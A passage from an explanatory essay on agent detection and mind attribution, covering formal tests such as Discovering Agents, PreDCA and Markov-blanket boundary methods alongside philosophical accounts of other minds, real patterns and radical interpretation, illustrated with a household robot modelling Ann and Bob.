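The set of devices matters as much as the set of goals. In theory, the device predictor could include every computer program, with shorter programs getting more weight. But one of those programs works out the best route to the red balloon and takes it. Any agent is then also a device, and its description as a device is longer than its description as an agent only by the length of a general planning routine. The agent explanation's advantage can never exceed that fixed amount, however long the modeller watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising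 programs that take a long time to run. This seems right for a real modeller, because a mind model is partly meant to save computation.

### Changing what actions do

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that such a rock may count as an agent under a test based on observed behaviour. They add that the test gets little evidence when a system has few options. Ann's choice between two doors takes one bit to record, and attributing a goal to her can't make that record much shorter.

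They instead define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change its shape if someone widened the pipe.

The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right ($D$), but the floor is icy, so its final position ($X$) matches its choice only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with 90% probability, and the mouse gets a utility ($U$) of 1 if it finds the cheese. Going right succeeds with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$, so the mouse goes right. If the cheese is on the left with 90% probability, going right succeeds only 30% of the time, and a mouse that knows this goes left. It should also go left if the cheese is usually on the right but the ice makes it slip the wrong way 75% of the time.

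To express this, Kenton and colleagues give every ordinary variable a *mechanism variable*, which sets how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of $X$, written $\tilde X$, is the chance of slipping. $\tilde U$ is the probability that the cheese is on each side, and $\tilde D$ is the mouse's decision rule. What marks the mouse as an agent is that $\tilde D$ responds to $\tilde X$ and $\tilde U$. The discovery procedure looks for responses of this kind:

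1. For every pair of variables, mechanisms included, the experimenter holds everything else fixed, varies one and checks whether the other changes. If it does, the experimenter draws an arrow between them.
2. For each arrow from one mechanism to another, such as $\tilde U \to \tilde D$, the experimenter cuts off everything that the first variable ($U$) affects. If $\tilde D$ still responds, the agent may care about $U$ for its own sake.
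3. The experimenter then cuts off everything that the second variable ($D$) affects. If $\tilde D$ now stops responding, it was responding because of what $D$ brings about.
4. An arrow that passes both checks makes the second variable a decision and the first a utility. Decisions and utilities linked by such arrows belong to one agent.

The arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$ passes. $U$ affects nothing further, so there is nothing to cut in step 2, and a mouse whose choices no longer affect its position has no reason to react to where the cheese is. The arrow from $\tilde X$ to $\tilde D$ fails at step 2, because the mouse stops adjusting to the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. These results imply that the mouse wants the cheese and cares about its position only as a means of getting it.

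All of this requires intervening as well as watching. In a grid that never changes, a hungry mouse and a clockwork mouse that always turns right produce the same data, and the experimenter can tell them apart only by moving the cheese. The mouse also needs a chance to learn that the cheese has moved. If the cheese moves once, unseen, even a very clever mouse goes the wrong way, so the change has to last over many trials or the agent has to learn of it in some other way, as Ann could if the experimenter told her.

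Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the right decisions, utilities and agents under five assumptions. One is that every agent responds optimally to every change, which people don't. If Bob moves the snacks for good and Ann keeps opening the old cupboard for a week out of habit, the procedure will class her as a device if the experiment ends within that week. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of agency on Kenton and colleagues' idea, and also requires the system to represent how its actions lead to outcomes.

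A modeller that can see a system's inner workings can also test whether its internal states can be interpreted as beliefs and its outputs as sensible actions, as Biehl and Virgo (2022) propose in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't observe the whole state.) The beliefs must change with each input as Bayes' rule requires, and the outputs must be the best ones given those beliefs and some goal. Ann would fail this test because her reasoning is imperfect and the definition requires exact Bayesian updating. Her mistake about the snack wouldn't matter, since the beliefs must be consistent but needn't be true. The test also requires a full account of the system's internal dynamics, which nobody has for a person.

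### Finding agents in a theory of the universe

In Vanessa Kosoy's much more demanding proposal, Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA), an AI would start from a hypothesis about the whole physical universe, find the agents in it, and work out which of them is its user.

The AI first has to know which programs the universe is running. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel) defines a mathematical operation for this, called the bridge transform. It takes a joint hypothesis about physics and the results of computations, and it relies on counterfactuals. Suppose a program tests whether a number is prime and answers "yes". Something in the world is running that program if a "no" answer would have made the world look different. Similarly, Ann's kitchen would look different if the program her brain runs had given a different output.

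Next, the AI measures how much of an agent each program is. Let $\pi_G$ be the policy that program $G$ actually follows, and $U(\pi)$ the utility that would result if $G$ followed $\pi$ instead. The measure asks how often a randomly drawn policy would do at least as well:

$$g(G \mid U) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi}\left[\,U(\pi) \ge U(\pi_G)\,\right]$$

If one random policy in 1,024 does as well as $G$, then $g$ is 10 bits. The final score is $g(G \mid U) - K(U)$, where $K(U)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes the utility function $U$. Subtracting $K(U)$ penalises goals that are tailored to whatever a system already does. For example, no policy can beat a stone at the goal of doing exactly what that stone does, but that goal takes a long description. As in Orseau and colleagues' test, the score is high when a short goal accounts for behaviour that would otherwise be unlikely.

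An agent is a *precursor* of the AI if it could have acted so that the AI's program never ran. For example, Ann is a precursor of the household robot if she could have decided not to switch it on. The AI then classifies its precursors, sets aside any that are clearly not human, and looks for its user among the rest.

The score depends heavily on how the AI draws its random policies. Suppose it treats all sequences of actions as equally likely. A person makes so many choices over a long life that the probability of matching them all by chance would be less than $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the number of bits needed to describe the person's brain. The goal "act exactly as this brain does" would then outscore any ordinary goal. A prior that favors simpler policies prevents this. It gives the brain's own policy a probability of at least about $2^{-K}$, so the goal gains at most about $K$ bits, and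 subtracting $K$ for the length of the description cancels that gain.

The rest of the proposal has gaps too. If, under the AI's hypothesis, it is certain that Ann switched it on, then asking what would have happened otherwise contradicts the hypothesis, and the definition of a precursor may miss her. Kosoy suggests also checking slightly vaguer hypotheses. Kosoy has said there is no concrete plan yet for the classification step. No computer can calculate $K(U)$ in general, so PreDCA is best read as a specification for some future method to approximate. Its main attraction is that it searches for programs rather than regions of space, so it doesn't need to draw a boundary around Ann's body.

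### Drawing the boundary

The other tests do need a line. The most discussed way to draw one is statistical. A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside: for anyone who knows the state of the blanket, the inside holds no further information about the outside. With $\mu$ for the inside, $\eta$ for the outside and $b$ for the blanket,

$$p(\eta, \mu \mid b) = p(\eta \mid b)\, p(\mu \mid b)$$

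*Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics* gives two examples. Sensory receptors and muscles separate a brain from the objects around it, and a membrane and protein filaments separate the inside of a bacterium from its surroundings. The four-part model of Ann has the same structure, because her mental state and the snack affect each other only through what she observes and does.

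Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets as a tool for statistical inference. Karl Friston later made them central to the free energy principle, a mathematical theory of how things persist as distinct from their surroundings. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2020), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, argue that the literature often conflates the two uses. A "Pearl blanket" is a feature of someone's model, while a "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary in the world, and establishing that requires strong extra assumptions. *The empire strikes back* (2021) replies that both are the same construct in different mathematical settings, and that one can use the free energy principle without claiming that blankets are real. *Multiscale integration* argues that blankets are real because they result from the system's own dynamics. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) argues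 that they depend on the observer.

A modeller can leave that dispute open, but it has to account for how common blankets are. *One person's modus ponens* (2022), which defends the free energy principle, reports a proof that nearly all systems with enough dimensions have blankets, at least in a weakened form that lets some influence through. This helps the principle apply widely, but it also means that a blanket is no evidence of an agent. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which uses blankets in its own theory of agency, also denies that having one makes a system alive, autonomous or an agent.

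Agents also move, which makes it hard to pick them out with Markov blankets in a low-level physical model. Abram Demski describes this problem in *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets* and credits it to Sam Eisenstat. The model's variables might be the contents of each patch of the kitchen at each moment, and a blanket is a fixed set of these variables. If Ann goes left when she smells toast and right when she hears the phone, no fixed set of patches contains all of her and nothing else. The modeller could use variables such as "the temperature of Ann's skin, wherever it is", but a model with those variables already represents Ann. John Wentworth replied that such variables are legitimate because a blanket can be any set of quantities with the right statistical property. Demski conceded that his argument had assumed too close a tie between blankets and a causal model, but he still doubted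 that blankets without this tie could supply the causal inputs and outputs that a perception function and a policy need.

*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) presents an algorithm that draws boundaries that can move. It labels each piece of data at each moment as inside, boundary or outside, and fits simple laws of motion at the same time. Nothing can pass from inside to outside without crossing the boundary. In simulations of a burning fuse, the "object" label moved with the flame, even though the burning material was new at every moment.

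The method found more than one solution for Newton's cradle, the row of hanging balls that click back and forth. In the most common solution, the object was whichever balls were moving, on either side. In the next most common, the object was the moving ball on one side, the environment was the moving ball on the other, and the still balls between them were the boundary. Both partitions are sensible, and Beck and Ramstead accept that blankets alone don't determine which of the exponentially many possible partitions to use. They therefore prefer the one that gives the simplest description of the whole. Their method finds objects, but an object with a good boundary, such as a flame, still has to be tested for agency.

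Social creatures cause a different difficulty, because agents that interact can look like a single agent. Gunnar Zarncke, in *Unsupervised agent discovery*, wrote a program that looks for agents in unlabelled streams of numbers. It groups variables that carry information about each other, checks whether each group has a blanket (allowing a small leak), and tries again with fewer groups if the check fails. It then sorts each group's variables into inputs, outputs and internal states. On simulated data, the program quickly merged agents that interacted or shared resources, because they weren't independent. It also counted separate solar panels that all responded identically to the sun as one agent. The method doesn't yet work on real-world data, and its results suggest that the more Ann and Bob cooperate, the harder they will be to tell apart by statistics alone.

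The modeller also has to keep track of who is who. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) points out that many methods find structures separately at each moment and then match them up, which tends to fail when similar things collide. If Ann and Bob squeeze past each other in a doorway and the robot swaps their labels, it will wrongly conclude that Ann moved the snack. Biehl instead searches for whole patterns across space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. Biehl notes that soap bubbles also have this property. The calculation is also infeasible for large systems.

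A household robot can avoid most of this trouble, because a vision system trained on labelled photographs will outline people and cats quite reliably. The harder methods matter when the modeller doesn't know what an agent will look like, as with a group of AI programs running across a network. In *Learning to See Agents with Deep Variational Inference*, Muppidi (2025) works on an intermediate case, where a system must pick out and model intentional agents from raw perceptual data without labels.

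### Thermostats, colonies, companies and puppets

Many cases are hard to classify because the answer depends on the boundary or variables chosen. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that agency in general depends on a frame, meaning a choice of boundary, causal variables, and standards for what counts as a meaningful goal and what counts as adapting. They borrow a simple example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick someone is holding is part of the person for some purposes and part of the world for others. Their argument is informal, and they leave a precise definition of frames to later work.

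*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then depend on perspective and couldn't be an objective feature of a system. It proposes three ordered classes of information processing, with agency possible only in the highest. This necessary condition could rule out candidates but couldn't confirm that any of them is an agent. Dependence on a frame is less of a problem for a modeller, because what it needs to predict usually determines the frame. Once the frame is fixed, one description can still predict much better than another.

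The thermostat is a borderline case for Orseau and colleagues, because "heat when the room is colder than the setting" and "keep the room close to the setting" are about equally simple. Kenton and colleagues get a clearer answer by imagining that someone has rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat would still switch the heater on when the room is cold, so it is a device, not an agent. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, they say that a policy is generally not an agent once a reinforcement learning system has finished learning it, but the training process that produced it is. The robot in Ann's kitchen only has to predict a thermostat that already exists, so the rule "heat when the room is colder than the setting" is enough.

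An ant colony can be modelled as a whole or ant by ant. Suppose the ants have a trail to a jam jar and someone moves the jar. The colony adapts by shifting its traffic to the new place, but each ant may go on following the same few rules about scent. *Multiscale integration* holds that boundaries are real, but it lets scientists choose among nested ones according to what they want to explain. The robot should probably model the colony as an agent that wants sugar if it is trying to keep ants out of the jam, but it should model a single ant as a device if it is trying to avoid stepping on it.

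Kenton and colleagues use a company as one of their standard examples of an agent. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different price if its customers became less sensitive to price, and an outsider can predict this without knowing who in the firm decides. The company's parts are agents too, and the discovery procedure doesn't always count agents correctly. It merges a person and a robot into one agent when they have the same utility. It can also find one agent or two in the same learning system, depending on how finely the experimenter divides the variables. A mind model of the company is better for predicting prices, while a mind model of a manager is better for predicting when the office will be empty. A modeller that keeps one for the company and one for each employee has to avoid counting actions twice, because the company's price change is also an action by one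 of its managers.

A language model playing a character has at least two candidate boundaries, one around the character and one around the system playing it. Suppose it is playing a thief in a story. If the user writes that the guard has moved to the back door, the thief goes in at the front, so within the story the thief's choices respond to what they would achieve. If the user then ends the game and asks for help with a tax form, the thief disappears and the same system carries on. To predict the next scene, a modeller should model the thief's mind, but to predict what the system will do with access to a bank account, it needs to model the larger system, which may be hard to outline. Zarncke notes that a language model can be spread over several computers and depend on human operators, and warns that overlooking a common cause can put the boundary in the wrong place.

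A hand puppet that walks straight to a balloon would pass Orseau and colleagues' test, because the test takes the puppet's boundary as given. Kenton and colleagues show how a similar error arises in their procedure. If a model leaves out the variable where the real decision happens, the procedure labels that decision's immediate effects as decisions. Adding the puppeteer's hand to the model corrects this. *When is an action caused from within?* (2019) would exclude the puppet by definition, since it suggests that an agent's actions must originate inside borders that the system itself maintains.

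Mistaking a puppet for an agent matters even to a modeller that only cares about where the puppet goes next. Suppose Bob is steering a delivery cart by remote control from the next room, through a camera on its roof. A modeller that treats the cart as the agent may work out that its front sensors can detect a cat asleep in front of its wheels, and conclude that the cart will stop. But Bob steers by what he sees through the camera, and he can't see the cat, so the modeller has to use Bob's perception function to predict the cart's path.

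## What is claimed when a mind is attributed

Once the household robot has classed Ann as an agent, it can store something like "Ann believes the snack is on the left" and use it to predict which door she opens. Philosophers disagree about whether such an attribution can be right or wrong in any sense beyond the accuracy of its predictions. A designer has to take a side, because the answer affects how far the robot can rely on the attribution in new situations. If the belief is a state inside Ann, it should also affect what she tells Bob and how surprised she is by an empty shelf, and a drug or an injury might alter it. If the attribution only summarises her past movements, the robot has no particular reason to expect any of this.

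### Two arguments for other minds

Philosophers usually start with the more basic question of how anyone knows that other people have minds. This is hard to answer because Bob knows about his own headache without observing himself, but knows about Ann's only through what she says and does. Telepathy wouldn't help, because any headache that Bob felt would be his own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* quotes A. J. Ayer's remark that "telepathy is no better than the telephone".

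John Stuart Mill answered in 1865 with an argument from analogy. Suppose Ann traps her finger in the cupboard door and winces:

1. Bob knows from his own case that such an injury makes him feel pain, and that the pain makes him wince.
2. Ann has a body like Bob's, with the same injury, and she winces as he would.
3. So Ann probably feels pain too.

Bertrand Russell later defended the argument and stated its principle more generally. If events of one kind have a certain sort of cause whenever we can check, then most events of that kind probably do, even when we can't check.

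But Bob can check only whether pain accompanies his own winces, so he is generalising from one person to billions. Ayer replied that people observe the link between a mental state and its behaviour on innumerable occasions. That doesn't help much, because Bob has observed the link only in himself. Someone who sees colours whenever music plays has also observed a link countless times, but would be wrong to conclude that everyone sees them.

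The philosopher Alec Hyslop repairs the argument by running it in the other direction. Similar behaviour need not have similar causes, and Ann's wince might have a purely physical one. Similar causes do have similar effects, however. If Bob's pain results from a physical state of his body, then the same physical state in Ann should produce pain in her. This is a better argument, but it weakens as the physical resemblance does, so it gives a robot very little to go on. (Norman Malcolm, following Wittgenstein, rejected the first premise instead, and denied that anyone learns what pain is from their own case.)

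The other classic answer doesn't rely on Bob's own case. It treats minds as physicists treat electrons, which nobody sees either:

1. Ann's behaviour follows patterns that need an explanation.
2. Beliefs, desires and feelings explain these patterns better than any rival does.
3. It is reasonable to accept the best available explanation.
4. So it is reasonable to accept that Ann has beliefs, desires and feelings.

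This version can extend to animals and other creatures unlike Bob, and David Chalmers thought it about as good a solution as we are going to get. The argument depends on its second premise. Robert Pargetter defended that premise against rival explanations that are easy to dismiss, such as God working other people like puppets. A purely physical explanation is much harder to rule out. A complete account of how light reaches Ann's eye, neurons fire and muscles contract would leave nothing for a belief to explain.

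There are two reasonable replies. Nobody has the complete physical account, so it isn't among the available explanations. It also may not compete with the mental explanation, because "Ann believes the snack is on the left" could describe the same neurons in less detail. Both replies work better for beliefs than for feelings. Andrew Melnyk argued that observable behaviour isn't enough evidence for another mind unless the observer adds what he knows from his own case, which would bring back the problem of generalizing from a single case. A robot that only needs to predict which door Ann opens can ignore that problem, since it needs to know her beliefs and goals but not how her headache feels.

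### Real patterns

If a belief is a less detailed description of Ann's brain and behaviour, does it describe anything real? In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) places his answer in the middle of a range that runs from Jerry Fodor, who holds that beliefs must be structures in the brain, written in a "language of thought", to Paul Churchland, who denies that there are any beliefs.

Dennett compares a belief to a centre of gravity. Nobody could find a chair's centre of gravity by taking the chair apart, but it helps predict when the chair will tip over. A concept can be well defined and still be useless to science. Dennett's example is his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost.

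Dennett uses data compression to separate the useful cases from the useless ones. He counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a full listing, whether or not anyone has found that description. For example, a grid of 900 dots might have alternating blocks of ten black and ten white dots, with some dots flipped at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are flipped, stating the rule and the nine positions, at about ten bits each, takes little more than 100 bits. If a quarter are flipped, an efficient code still needs only about 730 bits. If half are flipped, the rule saves nothing.

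Beliefs and goals can pass this test without predicting everything. Dennett estimates that treating a chess opponent as rational usually rules out about ninety percent of the legal moves. If the moves were otherwise equally likely, this would shorten a record of the game by about 3.3 bits per move, or more than 130 bits over forty moves. Ann's beliefs are real in this sense if the rule that she goes where she last saw the snack, together with a list of exceptions, is shorter than a record of every door she opened.

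Because a pattern can have exceptions, two observers might attribute different beliefs to Ann, count different actions as exceptions, and predict her actions about equally well overall. Dennett accepts that there may then be no further fact about what she believes. Fodor's view implies that there is such a fact, because the relevant sentence is either in her brain or not.

### The lookup-table machine

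Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argues that behaviour can't settle whether a system is intelligent. He starts from a generous version of the Turing test, under which a system is intelligent if it is disposed to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say to it. He then describes a machine that would pass. Its programmers write out every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. Each time someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and prints the next line. Block concludes that the machine has no intelligence, because the programmers did all the thinking behind its replies.

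Block claims only that some ways of producing sensible behaviour, such as looking it up, don't count as intelligence. He doesn't require intelligent systems to work as people do. If Martians behaved like us but their psychology worked on quite different principles, he would call it chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent.

Dennett's compression test seems to give the opposite result. An observer could summarise the machine's replies by crediting it with beliefs, just as with a person, so the pattern is there. Whether the machine has beliefs then depends on whether a pattern in its behaviour is enough.

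No one could build such a machine. If a person could make any of 1,000 remarks at each of 30 turns, the table would need about $10^{90}$ replies, and the observable universe has about $10^{80}$ atoms. Anything that converses sensibly for an hour must therefore generate its replies by a more compact process, which probably uses the same stored information for many of them. This makes long stretches of good behaviour decent evidence about what is inside a system, even if Block is right that they don't define intelligence. Short stretches are weak evidence. Block describes a program by Joseph Weizenbaum, about 200 lines long, that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

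The table also shows when a designer needs to care about what is inside another agent. A robot that only talked with the machine during its hour could predict it equally well by attributing beliefs and goals to it, even if the robot was wrong about how the machine works. But if a technician edited one entry in the table, only one reply in one conversation would change. Changing Ann's belief about the snack would change which door she opens, what she tells Bob and what she puts on the shopping list. A modeller that has to predict the effects of damage, drugs or edits to a network is therefore claiming that one internal state affects many actions, which is more than claiming that a pattern exists.

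### Radical interpretation

Donald Davidson and David Lewis each proposed a method for choosing which beliefs to attribute, which neither Dennett's test nor Block's machine provides. Both called the task of making sense of someone from scratch "radical interpretation".

In a 1973 essay, Davidson imagines an interpreter who knows neither a speaker's language nor his beliefs. The speaker, Kurt, says "Es regnet". Knowing what Kurt believes would let the interpreter work out what his words mean, and vice versa. Davidson solves this problem with a principle of charity, under which she assumes that Kurt's beliefs are, in her view, mostly true. If Kurt accepts the sentence when it is raining near him and rejects it otherwise, it probably means that it is raining. Davidson thought that interpreters must be charitable, because a creature whose beliefs were mostly false would not have recognisable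 beliefs about anything.

In 1974, Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man named Karl and having to work out from those facts what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Lewis's version of the principle of charity attributes to Karl the beliefs and desires he ought to have, given his life history. A second principle requires these beliefs and desires to give Karl good reasons for what he does.

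Ann's case shows why both principles are needed. Her walk to the left cupboard makes sense if she wants the snack and thinks it is on the left, but also if she wants to avoid the snack and thinks it is on the right. Block credits Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach with the general point that no desire is tied to a particular behaviour, because what people do also depends on what they believe. For example, someone who wants an ice cream won't reach for one that they believe is a tube of axle grease. Both accounts of Ann make her rational, but her history favours the first, because she saw the snack on the left and has always liked snacks. Lewis's principle of charity predicts her false belief, since her evidence supports it. Davidson's allows for it, because it requires only that her beliefs be mostly true.

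Lewis doubted that two very different interpretations could both satisfy every proper constraint. If someone found such a pair, he wrote, it would show only that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. Recent mathematical results show how many interpretations remain if rationality is the only constraint.

### Every system has an interpretation

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ask which goals and beliefs can consistently be attributed to a system, given how it would respond to every possible series of inputs. A companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), contains the proofs.

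They pair the system's policy $\pi$ with an imagined environment $\varepsilon$, which they call a *teleo-environment*. It receives the system's actions and returns observations, as an ordinary environment does. At each step it also produces a signal for "success" or "nothing yet", which the system never observes. The attributed goal is to make success happen at least once. If $S(\pi, \varepsilon)$ is the probability of that, then $\varepsilon$ is a permissible attribution when no other policy would do better:

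$$S(\pi, \varepsilon) \ge S(\pi', \varepsilon) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi'$$

The environment $\varepsilon$ represents the system's beliefs and its goal together. Ann's environment might be a kitchen where the snack is still on the left and success means eating it. It need not resemble the real kitchen.

With so few requirements, every system has at least one permissible attribution. A simple example is what McGregor and colleagues call the "doom" environment, in which success never happens. No policy then does better than any other, so a rock's behaviour counts as being as rational as Ann's. This attribution is useless because it fits all behaviour equally well.

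A more informative attribution would make the observed policy the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues prove that such an attribution exists exactly when the system is deterministic, meaning it never chooses at random. To show that every deterministic policy $\pi$ has one, they build an environment that offers a three-in-four chance of success at each step, as long as the system does exactly what $\pi$ would do. After any departure, success becomes impossible. A system that follows $\pi$ forever succeeds with probability 1. One that always departs at the third step gets only three chances, so it succeeds with probability $1 - (1/4)^3$, or 98.4%.

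A random policy can't be the only best one because its success probability is an average of those of the fixed policies it mixes. Suppose Ann tosses a coin to choose a cupboard. Her chance of success is halfway between her chances if she always went left and if she always went right. If one side is better, she should always choose it, and if the sides are equal, all three policies tie.

The environment determines the behaviour, but the same deterministic policy can be uniquely best in many environments that have little in common, so the environment can't be inferred from the behaviour alone.

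Limited memory creates an exception. In a version of a known puzzle, a driver must take the second exit from a motorway but can't remember passing the first. The driver will miss both exits by always continuing and take the first by always exiting. If the driver exits with probability $p$ each time, the chance of success is $p(1-p)$. This is highest at $p = 1/2$, so the only best policy for a driver with no memory is to toss a fair coin at each exit.

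### Acting as if success has not come yet

The imagined environment also has to change as the system learns. McGregor and colleagues prove that if $\varepsilon$ is permissible now, an updated version will be permissible after the next step. The update uses Bayes' rule to take account of what the system did and observed, but it also assumes that success hasn't happened yet, even if it has.

Their example can be put in everyday terms. Ann wants at least one message to reach Bob, and has sent one that had a 90% chance of arriving. If it arrived, he has gone to the café; otherwise, he is still at home. Ann doesn't know which, and she can send one more message, to one of the two places. By ordinary Bayesian updating, Bob has a 90% chance of being at the café. But Ann should send the message to his home, because if he is at the café, she has already succeeded. Sending it home guarantees that at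 least one message reaches him, while sending it to the café leaves her chance at 90%.

Ann therefore acts exactly like someone who is certain that Bob is at home, and a modeller using the special update rule attributes that certainty to her. McGregor and colleagues also show that ordinary updating works instead if the environment is rewritten so that success can happen only once. Ann then believes that Bob is probably at the café, and she has nothing to gain by writing to him there. Both attributions predict the same message, so a modeller would need some other behaviour, such as her answer when someone asks where Bob is, to tell them apart.

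The rule fails for the driver with no memory. After the driver passes the first exit, the best policy is to take the next one, but the driver still tosses a coin.

### Looking inside the system

McGregor and colleagues use only a system's behaviour. Biehl and Virgo, whose test for agents uses internal states, show how much more an interpretation then has to explain. It assigns to each internal state $m$ a belief $\psi(h \mid m)$, the probability of each hidden state $h$ of an imagined world. Suppose the machine takes action $a$, receives input $i$ and moves to state $m'$. Its new belief must then be the one that Bayes' rule gives:

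$$\psi(h' \mid m') = \frac{\sum_h \kappa(h', i \mid h, a)\, \psi(h \mid m)}{\sum_{h,\, h''} \kappa(h'', i \mid h, a)\, \psi(h \mid m)}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the imagined world's rule for what happens next. In one example, the machine's state is a number between 0 and 1. A fixed formula changes the number after each input, and the machine takes one action if the number is below 0.1188 and another if it isn't. This behavior fits a known decision problem if the number is interpreted as the machine's probability that the world is in the first of two hidden states. The rewards that define the goal belong to the interpretation and appear nowhere in the machine.

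Dennett asks whether attributing beliefs to a system improves prediction, whereas Biehl and Virgo ask whether the attribution is consistent with what happens inside the system. Their test is stricter in some ways, but it still allows empty interpretations. Any deterministic machine can be interpreted as acting in a world whose hidden state is always an exact copy of the machine's own, and as being rewarded for whatever it does in that state. Under this interpretation, its belief about the hidden state is always certain, every update follows Bayes' rule, and every action is the best one. Block's lookup table would pass the test in this way.

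### What makes an attribution informative

Consistency is therefore too easy to achieve, and a designer who claimed only that Ann's behaviour was consistent with some beliefs and goals would be claiming almost nothing. McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework has no way to rank attributions, which they call a crucial missing component. They also think this raises a problem for the Bayesian agent-or-device test, which is meant to recognise agents from their behaviour. But that test already weighs explanations by their simplicity, which the empty attributions lack.

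Suppose Ann visits the kitchen ten times. Before each visit she sees the snack on either the left or the right, and on each visit she opens one of two doors. She might have to choose after any of 2,046 different series of sightings, so a complete list of her choices takes 2,046 bits. An environment that punishes every departure from her actual policy has to contain that whole list, so it is no shorter. It also can't predict her choices, because the robot has to know what Ann would do in all 2,046 cases before it can write the environment down. The hypothesis "She wants the snack and thinks it is where she last saw it" fits on one line. The robot can form it after a few visits, and the next visit could show that it is false.

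Millhouse (2021) uses simplicity to strengthen the case that Dennett's patterns are real. On Millhouse's account, a physical system is a good instance of a pattern when a short program can translate from the system to the pattern. This excludes far-fetched interpretations, such as finding a game of chess in the motion of air molecules, because the translation would have to supply the whole game. A modeller needs more than a short translation, however. If the imagined world is a copy of the machine, the translation is trivial, but the imagined world contains all the complexity. The modeller therefore also has to count the length of the attributed beliefs and goals.

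The principle of charity also helps. Davidson and Lewis use it to tie a system's beliefs to its real environment, which McGregor and colleagues deliberately ignore. Nothing in Ann's life would lead a reasonable person to think that success was impossible, or that opening the wrong door on a Tuesday would doom her. A modeller can apply the principle by giving more prior weight to beliefs that the target's evidence supports.

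These constraints still leave some freedom. The length of a description depends on which concepts the language has words for, and Lewis later argued that interpreters must also favour natural categories over contrived ones. An impossibility result about inferring preferences shows that simplicity can also pick the wrong division between what someone wants and how they reason. Some differences between beliefs are too fine for any of the formal methods here to capture. In an example from McGregor and colleagues, someone believes that a jar holds seven biscuits but not that this number squared is 49. Their framework can't separate the two beliefs because both describe the same situation, even though only the second helps with a question about squares.

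For most of a household robot's work, the sensible position is close to Dennett's. "Ann believes the snack is on the left" means that this description predicts her behavior better, for its length, than the alternatives, including those without beliefs. That is a factual claim about Ann, and it can be false. For the remote-controlled delivery cart, it would be false to attribute beliefs based on the cart's front sensors, because beliefs based on what Bob sees predict its path better.

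### Beliefs without consciousness

Attributing a mind to a target does not establish that the target is conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be it. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes an early passage in which Dennett holds that some computers are intentional systems because people predict them most efficiently by treating them as rational, whether or not any computer can be conscious.

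Behaviour is also weaker evidence of feeling than of intelligence. Block discusses Hilary Putnam's imaginary "super-super-spartans", who feel pain but have no disposition to show it, and their opposites, perfect pretenders who feel nothing. Both seem possible, so no pattern of behaviour guarantees pain or rules it out. It is much harder to imagine something perfectly pretending to be intelligent without being intelligent, and making a case for that took an example as extravagant as the lookup table. A modeller can therefore become fairly confident about what a target believes and wants while remaining unsure whether it feels anything. Conversely, someone may be sure that a newborn feels pain without crediting it with any beliefs about cupboards.

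Disputes about whether language models have beliefs often combine several of these questions. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) distinguishes three views of what would count as a belief. On a dispositional view, a model believes something if it is disposed to act accordingly. On a representational view, it must have the right internal representation. On Dennett's view, attributing the belief must be useful. Ward treats consciousness separately and finds mixed evidence on agency, which includes having beliefs and goals. Some researchers doubt that language models could have mental states even in principle.

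Ward raises the difficulty that a model's behaviour can change with irrelevant details of its instructions. A model might name Canberra as Australia's capital when asked directly, but include a flight to Sydney when planning a trip to "the capital". Each exception makes "it believes the capital is Canberra" a less useful summary of the model's behaviour. If the answer stays the same across rewordings, languages and travel plans, the summary is good by Dennett's standard. Someone who holds the representational view would also look for a state inside the network that all these answers depend on, and would expect the answers to change together when an engineer alters that state.

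## Choosing how to represent another agent's mind

The household robot could represent Ann's belief that the snack is on the left as an entry in a table of beliefs, a list of numbers from a neural network, a setting in its own decision system, or a line in a program. It can use any of these to predict that Ann will open the left door. They differ in what the robot needs before it can make the prediction, and in how well they work when Ann does something new.

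In *Modeling Human Behavior*, Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2022) distinguish between models that learn patterns of behaviour from experience and models whose designers specify mechanisms such as belief and bias directly. This distinction is a useful start, although several recent designs combine both approaches.

### Writing down a planner

An explicit planner is the mind model from Ann's kitchen written out by hand. It stores the target's beliefs as probabilities and its goals as a utility for each outcome. It then works out the expected utility of each action and turns the results into a policy, usually with this formula:

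$$\pi(a \mid m) = \frac{e^{\beta\, EU_m(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta\, EU_m(a')}}$$

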